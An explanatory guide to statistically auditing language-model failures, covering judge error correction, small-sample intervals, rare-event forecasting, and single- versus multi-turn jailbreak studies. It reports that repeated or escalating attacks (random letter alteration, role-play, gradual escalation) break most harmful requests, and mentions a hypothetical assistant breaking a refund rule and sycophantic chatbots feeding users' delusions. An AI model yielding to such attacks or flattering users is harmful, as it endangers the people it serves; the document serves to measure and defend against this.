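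Disagreement between repeated answers can reveal errors. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. They compared ways of detecting its wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing five answers to the same question scored 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on math. The best signal from a single answer scored 0.56 on trivia and 0.68 on math, among signals that included the answer's length and the model's stated confidence. But comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

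### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers built a test around this problem and tried it on 18 models (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly four times each (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

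The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated in relatively few families. Another model with the same single-try score could be much less consistent, and only the repeats and variants would show it. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the confidence intervals allow for this clustering by resampling whole families instead of single questions.

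The exam measures capability, not whether a model follows rules, and its error rates don't describe everyday use. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and they limited the exam to single-turn tasks. For auditors, the exam shows that a model can have a good average on single tries and still be unreliable on a noticeable number of tasks.

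### When most flags are false

Suppose that the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, and that the judge catches 90% of failures but also wrongly flags 1% of good answers. For 100,000 independent answers, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are real failures. An auditor who reports the flag rate as the failure rate will report 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. A larger sample won't correct this, because the number of false flags grows with the sample.

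If the judge's two error rates are known, the auditor can correct the flag rate:

failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true rate. The formula dates from 1978 and is named after Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates their error rates from answers that people have also scored.

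The correction works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. If the true false-flag rate is 1% and the auditor believes it is 0.9%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, twice the true value. If the auditor believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating a false-flag rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 good answers scored by people.

Real calibration sets are far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge model wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative examples, or 3.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the flag rate falls below 3.2% and carries the uncertainty about the judge's error rates into its final intervals, as any audit that uses the formula should. Calibration results may also not transfer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*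 (2026) points out that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that the judge errs equally often on both.

Running the same judge on an answer again adds little information, because a judge that misreads an answer tends to misread it every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied the design effect to repeated ratings and found that, on one test, ten ratings by the same judge were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

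### Checking flagged and unflagged answers

When failures are rare, it is better to have people review every flag. At a minute each, the 1,089 flags would take about 18 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 90 failures and discard the rest, so the auditor no longer needs to know the false-flag rate. The estimated failure rate, 0.09%, is slightly too low because the judge missed ten failures.

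Reviewing flags can't show how many failures the judge missed, and the number may be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of AI agents handling customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, which made the correction formula useless. A near-zero flag rate from such a judge is not evidence that failures are rare.

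The auditor therefore also has to sample unflagged answers and have people score them. If the judge catches only 20% of failures in the example, about 80 remain among the 99,000 or so unflagged answers, and a sample of 3,700 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If it catches 90%, only ten remain, and a 95% chance of including one requires a sample of about 30,000. Sampling unflagged answers can expose a very bad judge with a reasonable amount of scoring, but it can't establish that a judge misses almost nothing.

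Mixing known failures into the items the judge reviews is an easier way to measure its catch rate. If the judge catches 90 of 100 planted failures, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The estimate will be too high if the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones.

### Patterns that appear by chance

Once the failures are confirmed, the shop's auditor might look for where they concentrate by comparing failure rates by language, topic, time of day, message length and dozens of other properties. If the auditor tests 40 independent properties at the usual 5% level and none is related to failure, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look significant.

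Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS that uses meaningless decoy properties. The auditor first fixes a list of yes/no properties and splits the scored answers into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between discovery-set answers with and without it. It then creates decoys by randomly shuffling the yes/no labels among those answers, and calculates the same differences for the decoys, where any difference is due to chance.

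The decoys determine how large a difference must be to pass. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys exceed some threshold. Since 2% of the decoys passed, about 0.2 of the 10 real properties would pass by chance, or roughly 3% of the 6 that passed. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is at most 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction in the holdout set.

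One test of JANUS used 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to look up codes in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to these long chains, but it confirmed none on samples from two public tests. In a separate analysis of one of those samples, a difference of 36 points in the discovery set shrank to 5 in the holdout set, which shows why the holdout set matters.

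When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern existed, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulations. Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, did so in 1.4% to 1.6% of simulations with the same holdout check, and it confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS in the lookup test. Auditors therefore have little reason to prefer the decoys, although decoys do make the role of chance easier to explain.

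JANUS also misses most moderate patterns at these sample sizes. It confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations, and did so in 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. The three tests had 58 to 66 errors each, while 1,000 ordinary queries to the shop's assistant would produce about ten errors. An AI auditor can at least test the pattern again by sending several hundred new queries to the suspect group and to a comparison group.

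### Confidence intervals for small samples

Subgroups and specialist tests often contain only a few dozen or a few hundred answers. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are too narrow for small samples. In simulations with 100 questions and true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

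The problem is worse for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, an audit of 100 queries has a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%. Across all audits of this size, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and is available in standard software. For 300 independent queries, the 95% intervals are:

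| Failures in 300 queries | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 1 | −0.3% to 1.0% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| 3 | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |

The Wilson limit for a clean result is higher than the 1% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance, instead of 5%, that the true rate lies above it.

These intervals still assume independent answers. For repeated or related prompts, *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation between answers from the data and can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. Clustered standard errors also require a reasonable number of separate clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals were still unreliable for small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster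 its own success rate.

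## Estimating failures rarer than the sample can show

By the rule of three, an auditor needs about three million answers without a failure to put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. An auditor with a smaller budget has to learn more from each query than whether the answer passed. Two queries can both get safe answers even though one had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and the other 1 in 10 billion. The auditor can measure those chances and extrapolate from them. Alternatively, the auditor can make failures artificially common, count them and correct for the change. Both methods rely on an assumption in place of the extra queries.

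### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test, which may contain no failures, to forecast how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to cause a failure.

The first step is to measure each query's elicitation probability, p. If the auditor can see the probability the model computes for each piece of text, they can multiply these to get the probability of a particular answer, even one the model never gives. The shop's auditor could choose one dangerous sentence about mixing cleaning products and compute its probability after each test question. This p understates the risk because it leaves out other dangerous wordings.

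The second step turns each p into a score, with higher scores for riskier queries:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The auditor therefore fits a straight line through the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest score represents the worst query in 100, and the highest represents the worst in 1,000. The auditor then extends the line to estimate the score of the worst query in a larger deployment.

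Suppose that the tenth-highest query has p = 0.000001 and the highest has p = 0.0001. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If the scores follow a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Score | p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
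| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The line also implies an overall failure rate of about 1.3 per million queries, found by averaging p over all queries, common and rare. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries is about 12%, far higher than the worst query's 1.7%, because the small risks of many queries add up. More than 90% of the estimated rate comes from the part of the line beyond the tested range, so the estimate depends heavily on the line staying straight there.

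The forecast also depends on a few queries. If the highest p in the test had been ten times lower, a line through the same two points would give a forecast of 0.03% for the worst query in 100,000. If it had been ten times higher, the forecast would be 18%. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity as a limitation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

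Jones and colleagues asked a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For an auditor, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it gives false reassurance.

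The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

A smaller experiment measured p by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku each query 100 times or more and checking the answers for a telltale keyword. The keyword check counts many wordings of a harmful answer, but 100 tries are too few to estimate a p far below 1% well. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst query in the larger set failed more than half the time.

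All the models in these experiments date from 2024, and a later test of the method on other models was less favorable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to 11 models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts marked as toxic. A response counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. In one of the worse examples, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

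Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the method makes two assumptions, that the scores continue in a straight line and that the test contains the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. To show what happens when the second assumption fails, they built a game in which users try to extract a password from a model. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line described only the ordinary attacks.

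This may explain why the two studies disagree. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about each substance by giving a model one set of instructions, so 1,000 of them probably resembled the other 99,000. Real users' queries are more varied, so an auditor who extrapolates from real traffic should not count on the forecast being too high.

Another favorable result is also limited evidence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the queries, which were randomly divided between the two, were all rewordings of 309 questions.

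### Sampling from a less safe copy

The same paper estimates p for a single query by making failures common. A developer can usually produce a copy of a model that refuses less, for instance by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. The auditor samples answers from this copy and weights each failure by how much likelier or less likely the original model was to give that answer:

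estimated p = (1/k) × Σ y_i × (P_i / Q_i)

Here k is the number of answers, and y_i is 1 if answer i is a failure and 0 otherwise. P_i and Q_i are the probabilities that the original and the copy, respectively, give answer i. If 30 of 100 answers from the copy are failures, and the original is on average 3,000 times less likely to give them, the estimate is 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, applies to answers the same correction used when risky queries are sampled more often.

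In tests on small open models, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, so the shop could not use it on a rented model.

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when given one try at each. After 10,000 tries at each, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobia also raised the failure probability of another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 harmless-looking versions. A very low p for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when the next customer asks the same thing in different words.

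### When the copy fails differently

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the copy fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the shop's assistant recommends one dangerous mixture in 1 of 100,000 answers and another in 1 of a million. The less safe copy recommends the second mixture constantly and the first almost never. A few hundred answers from the copy will probably include the second mixture but not the first, so the estimate will be about 1 in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million. If the first mixture does appear, its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

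*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Its method trains the copy to produce the rare event more often, and a penalty limits this training if a few answers start to dominate the weights. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. Each event was the appearance of a particular piece of text, which made its true probability easy to check. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

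Checking whether a copy fails in the same ways as the original requires a large collection of the original's failures. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built one from a billion answers by Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to 20 real user prompts. They chose 21 combinations of a prompt and a behavior that a text search can recognize, such as swearing or switching into Chinese, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then tested whether each sampling method missed failures typical of the original, and whether it produced failures that the original would almost never produce.

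No method produced results close to the true failures with little compute. Writing special instructions for the model or shifting its activations took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and remained far from the true failures. Training a copy of the model on real examples of the behavior did worse at first, but it matched those methods after about a million runs and kept improving. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work clearly did better.

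However, collecting 100 real examples of a behavior with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about ten million answers. By then, plain sampling has already measured the rate to within about 10%, so collecting the examples saves no queries on the estimate. They may still help to show what the failures look like.

### Following the path between two models

Another method from 2026, logit path extrapolation, also uses a less safe copy but avoids the weights. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next piece of text. The auditor mixes the logits of the two models in varying proportions, measures the failure rate of each mixture, and extends the trend to the pure original:

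mixed logits = a × original + (1 − a) × less safe copy

In experiments on Qwen 3 4B, once the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as a increased. If mixtures with a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 fail in 30%, 3% and 0.3% of answers, extending the line gives 0.03% for the original, at a = 1.

The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to distinguish requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would answer less often. It matched the accuracy of plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer sampled responses, and it did better than importance sampling. The test measured how well the method ranks requests by risk, so the 30-fold reduction doesn't necessarily apply to estimating the rate itself.

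The main objection is again that the copy may fail differently from the original. In the example of the two mixtures, adding more of the copy makes only the second recommendation more common, so the line gives an estimate of about one in a million and misses the more frequent failure. One proposed remedy limits how much the mixing can multiply the original probability of any piece of text. That would keep the copy's most common failures from dominating the others, but the results might no longer follow a straight line.

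### Working without a less safe copy

An auditor with only black-box access can still estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps, if failures come in degrees. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this for excessively long answers. The auditor might send 100 random prompts, keep the 10 with the longest answers, and vary them to get 100 prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of those 10. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If 20 of the 100 answers exceed the chosen length limit after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000, from a few hundred queries.

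Eshra and colleagues tested the method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and sometimes needed only 200 queries. Their prompts were strings of word fragments generated by a formula, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate failure rates in real use. The method also needs a score that rises before the failure occurs. Answer length is one such score, but an assistant may go straight from a safe answer to a dangerous recommendation.

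The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, studies the general problem, which it calls low-probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that plain sampling will almost always return zero for both a 1 in 10^10 event and a 1 in 10^20 event, so it can't distinguish them. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two alternatives, importance sampling over inputs and activation extrapolation. The first favors inputs likely to cause the event. The second fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculates how much of it falls in the region that would produce the event.

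ARC tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on tiny models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling. ARC is still more interested in activation extrapolation, because it can work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Hash functions, for example, scramble data so that finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the scrambling as random.

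The events in these tests were single pieces of text, and the researchers drew the parts of each input string independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same kind of event by moving through successive score levels, much as Eshra and colleagues do. None of this work yet gives an auditor a way to estimate how often a large assistant will give dangerous advice in conversation.

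### Forecasting repeated attacks

Attackers can try the same request many times, and an auditor may want to know how many requests will eventually succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' success probabilities per attempt follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If n attempts per request break a share A(n) of the requests, the forecast for N attempts is:

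A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

The auditor estimates α from how the successes are spread among the requests. A small α means many requests are very hard to break, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse. If 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and α is 0.3, the forecast is 80% after 1,000 attempts and 90% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tried three attack methods on two models with 159 harmful requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which assumes that any request that failed in all 100 attempts would never succeed, was off by 12.04 points.

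The ranking of attack methods can also change as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals worked less often on the first attempt than adding text from a model trained to write attacks. Random alteration overtook the trained model at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. An audit that tries each attack once could therefore identify the wrong method as the greater threat.

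The formula approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so a forecast far beyond the data will be too high if the model will never comply with some requests. The experiments went no further than about 20 times the number of attempts measured. The value of α applies only to the combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced it.

### Triggers outside the sampling frame

All these methods estimate how often a failure occurs for given queries or a given source of queries, so none can estimate a failure whose trigger lies outside that source. Fault C begins at turn 15, so its probability is zero after any single-turn query. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores from single-turn queries and extending it to a billion more such queries would not reveal the fault. A less safe copy of the assistant may break the refund rule on the first turn, but weighting its answers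 correctly gives the original assistant's first-turn rate, which is zero.

A trigger can also be in the frame but missing from the sample. Questions about combining cleaning products make up 0.05% of the shop's traffic, so 1,000 random queries have a 61% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores would then come from other topics. The auditor should sample suspect strata separately before extrapolating. For Fault B, 150 queries in the right stratum will probably find the fault, so there is no need to extrapolate.

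Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases, so checking that the test queries resemble real ones overall doesn't solve the problem. In their construction for a deployment of a million queries, a difference in two of every million queries is enough to produce such a gap.

As a possible solution, ARC suggests testing on a source so broad that every possible real query has some chance of appearing, though that chance may be extremely small. If the trigger is a particular string of ten words, as a deliberately hidden one might be, and the source picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, the chance is 1 in 10^30. Researchers have checked the methods described here against known probabilities only down to about one in a billion.

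## How long each conversation should run

Fault C, the forbidden refund promise, starts at turn 15, so an audit can find it only if some of its conversations run that long. But every extra turn uses a query that could have gone to another topic. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the auditor can run 1,000 conversations of one turn, 50 of 20 turns or 10 of 100 turns. Each plan is the best of the three for some kind of fault.

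### The chance of a failure by a given turn

Let h_t be the chance that the model fails at turn t if it has not failed earlier in the conversation. The model gets through T turns without a failure only if it avoids one at every turn, so:

F(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

F(T) is the chance of a failure by turn T. If the auditor runs c independent conversations of T turns each:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − F(T))^c

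If h is the same at every turn, this becomes 1 − (1 − h)^(cT), and only the total number of turns matters. At 0.3% per turn, all three plans have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

For Fault C, h is zero for the first 14 turns and 1% at each turn after that. A 20-turn conversation includes six risky turns, so F(20) is 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9%. Fifty such conversations include 300 risky turns and have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, while 1,000 single-turn conversations include no risky turns.

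The chance of failure can also fall as the conversation goes on. If it starts at 1% and halves with every turn, F(T) stays below 2% however long the conversation runs, so the auditor should keep starting new conversations.

| Chance of failure at each turn | 1,000 single turns | 50 conversations of 20 turns | 10 conversations of 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% at first, then halving every turn | Over 99.9% | 63% | 18% |
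| Fault C: zero until turn 14, then 1% | 0% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Certain after turn 15, but only in 5% of topics | 0% | 92% | 40% |

A failure rate per conversation means little without the conversation's length. For the same assistant, fault C occurs in 5.9% of 20-turn conversations and 58% of 100-turn conversations.

### What length costs

The last row of the table shows the main reason to avoid very long conversations. Suppose the assistant always promises a forbidden refund right after turn 15, but only in conversations about 5% of topics, such as warranty claims. Fifty conversations on randomly chosen topics have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of including at least one such topic, while ten have only a 40% chance. Each of the ten long conversations also continues for more than 80 turns after the fault has either appeared or can no longer appear on that topic.

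The best plan for this fault is 62 conversations of 16 turns, with a 96% chance of detection. Running each conversation for 20 turns lowers that chance by only four percentage points, but an auditor who stops at turn 15 finds nothing. An auditor who doesn't know where a fault starts is therefore safer running conversations somewhat too long than too short.

Most real faults probably depend on both the turn and the topic. When they do, turns from the same conversation need the same correction as repeated answers to one prompt.

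Longer conversations also cost more per query, because the model processes the earlier turns again at each new turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model processes T(T + 1)/2 turns' worth of text in a conversation of T turns. Fifty conversations of 20 turns take about ten times as much processing as 1,000 single-turn conversations, and ten conversations of 100 turns take about fifty times as much. Discounts for text that the provider has already processed reduce the difference in price.

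An audit that finds no failures should report separate upper limits on the failure rate for early and late turns. Fifty conversations of 20 turns contain 250 turns in positions 1 to 5, 450 in positions 6 to 14 and 300 in positions 15 to 20. If the chance of failure doesn't depend much on the topic, the rule of three gives upper limits of about 1.2%, 0.7% and 1% on the average chance of failure per turn in these ranges. The audit provides no limit for turn 21 onward.

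### Estimating the chance from recorded conversations

Logs or a pilot test can show where failures start. The estimate of h_t is the number of conversations that first fail at turn t, divided by the number that reached turn t without a failure. If 400 of the shop's conversations reach turn 15 without a failure and 4 of them fail at that turn, h₁₅ is about 1%.

Comparing the average length of failed and successful conversations can mislead in either direction. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of real use, participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12.0% of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, and successful ones averaged 3.12. Length may have caused some of the failures, but people also send more messages because the first answer was bad.

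Automated attacks usually produce the opposite pattern, because the attacker stops after succeeding. The successful attacks that *PsychoPass* (2026) analyzed ended after 3.3 turns on average, while every unsuccessful one ran to the limit of eight. Auditors can avoid mistaking long conversations for safer ones by dividing the number of successes at each turn by the number of conversations still running.

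The estimate from logs still applies only to users who stay in the conversation. Users who reach turn 15 may have unusually difficult problems, so an auditor who extends easy conversations to 20 turns may see a different failure rate.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models (models whose weights are not public). Conley and Chang are researchers at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They report results for 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations overall. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could adapt to the model's answers, a technique the next section covers.

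| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −35 |

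Eight of the 15 models' rates changed by more than 15 points from single-turn to multi-turn testing. Five rose, and three, all versions of Amazon's Nova, fell. A buyer comparing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on single-turn rates would have seen almost no difference, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice as high.

The single-turn column gives the share of prompts that succeed, whereas the multi-turn column gives the share of attacks that succeed. Each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. For GPT-5.4, the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be about 25% if all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, or about 74% if they are independent.

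This clustering also makes the multi-turn rates less certain than they would be with the same number of independent attacks. Each model faced about 466 attacks in only about 97 conversations. If the attacks in a conversation always had the same result, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 would be about 9 points instead of 4, but its 22-point increase would still be clear. For Claude Opus 4.5, the margin would be about 6 points, not far below its 9-point increase.

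The attacks also differed, with the single-turn prompts using templates such as paraphrase and impersonation, and the multi-turn attacks using strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. Cisco selected the prompts partly for their high success rates, and it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. The results are good evidence that a single-turn score can't replace a multi-turn test, but they don't show how much of the change comes from conversation length.

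### Whether long conversations are only extra attempts

A multi-turn attack could have a higher success rate simply because it gives the attacker several chances. If each try at GPT-5.4 succeeded independently with a probability of 2.74%, about ten tries would reach its multi-turn rate of 24.68%. The same calculation gives about five tries for Claude Opus 4.5 and about seven for Gemini 3 Pro. Repeated tries at one request are rarely independent, so more would be needed in practice. But Feng and colleagues, as described earlier, broke most requests just by repeating single-turn attacks.

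If this explanation is right, auditors could replace long conversations with cheap, repeated single-turn attempts. But extra attempts can't explain why the Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, since more tries can only raise the chance that at least one attack succeeds. For those models, some of the difference must come from the attacks used, how Cisco counted them, or the conversation itself.

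*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixed the number of turns, the number of retries and the choice of judge, which substantially changed the ranking of attack methods. This suggests that published success rates partly measure how much searching the attacker could do.

An auditor can separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the number of tries by giving the same attacker the same harmful goals, with ten queries for each goal, in two groups. In one group, all ten queries form a single conversation. In the other, each query starts a new conversation, but the attacker can still read the earlier answers. The same judge then counts the goals for which at least one answer was a failure. Because the attacker has the same information and number of tries in both groups, any difference between them comes from the model seeing its earlier turns. Distinguishing attack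 success rates of 25% and 15% with 80% power requires about 250 goals per group.

A third group could put nine unrelated turns before a single harmful request. If the request succeeds more often there than in a new conversation, length matters even when the earlier turns aren't meant to persuade the model.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found support for the extra-attempts explanation in *PersistBench*, which tests whether assistants misuse stored facts about a user, for instance by agreeing with the user's known opinions. They placed 150 test queries at the end of longer conversations, some of which led up to the query and some of which were unrelated to it. The failure rate on the final answer stayed close to the single-turn rate. The share of conversations with any failure was close to the share of queries that failed at least once in three single-turn tries, so the researchers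 consider the single-turn test an efficient substitute for longer conversations.

That result may not apply to faults like Fault C. The stored facts were in the model's instructions from the start, so the failure didn't need a long conversation to develop. Many models also gave in to users' opinions in over 95% of single-turn cases, which left little room for an increase.

In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a small model to write messages that make other models fail. They compared attacks of one message with attacks of two, and the results were mixed. In tests of whether a model forgets a user's preferences, two messages worked better on all five models. In tests with harmful requests, one message worked better on four of the five; on one of those, it succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for two messages.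 Doubling the number of turns generally did not double the number of failures found, but later turns revealed failures that single messages had missed. The researchers suspect that training an attacker is harder over several turns, so some of the poor results may reflect weak attacks rather than robust models.

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) used no attacker and asked three models the same yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths. The effect of length differed between models, and single-turn tests didn't reveal it. An auditor therefore can't measure the effect on one model and apply the result to another.

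### Safeguards that weaken under repetition

Extra attempts raise the chance of at least one failure, but they don't make each new answer more likely to fail. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how likely each new answer was to fail. They had a model play a user who keeps pursuing the same harmful goal, and let every conversation continue after a failure.

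The study tested three open models with two harmful requests. Depending on the model and request, the share of safe answers fell from 85–100% at the first answer to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. (The study counts both sides' messages, so it calls these depths 1, 11 and 101.) The decline began around the second answer. If each answer had been a fresh try with the same chance of failure, the share would have stayed level.

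These shares can't serve as h_t in the formula, which needs the chance of a first failure. Once a model has given an unsafe answer, it may keep giving them. Salmani and Lewis also caution that length, repetition and the model's own earlier answers increased together, so they can't tell which caused the decline. The largest model they tested had 26 billion parameters, and one automatic judge scored every answer.

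### Drift in ordinary conversations

A long conversation can go wrong even when the user isn't attacking the model. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which extended use of a chatbot led someone to firmly believe something outlandish, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Each answer may look harmless to a judge who doesn't read the rest of the conversation.

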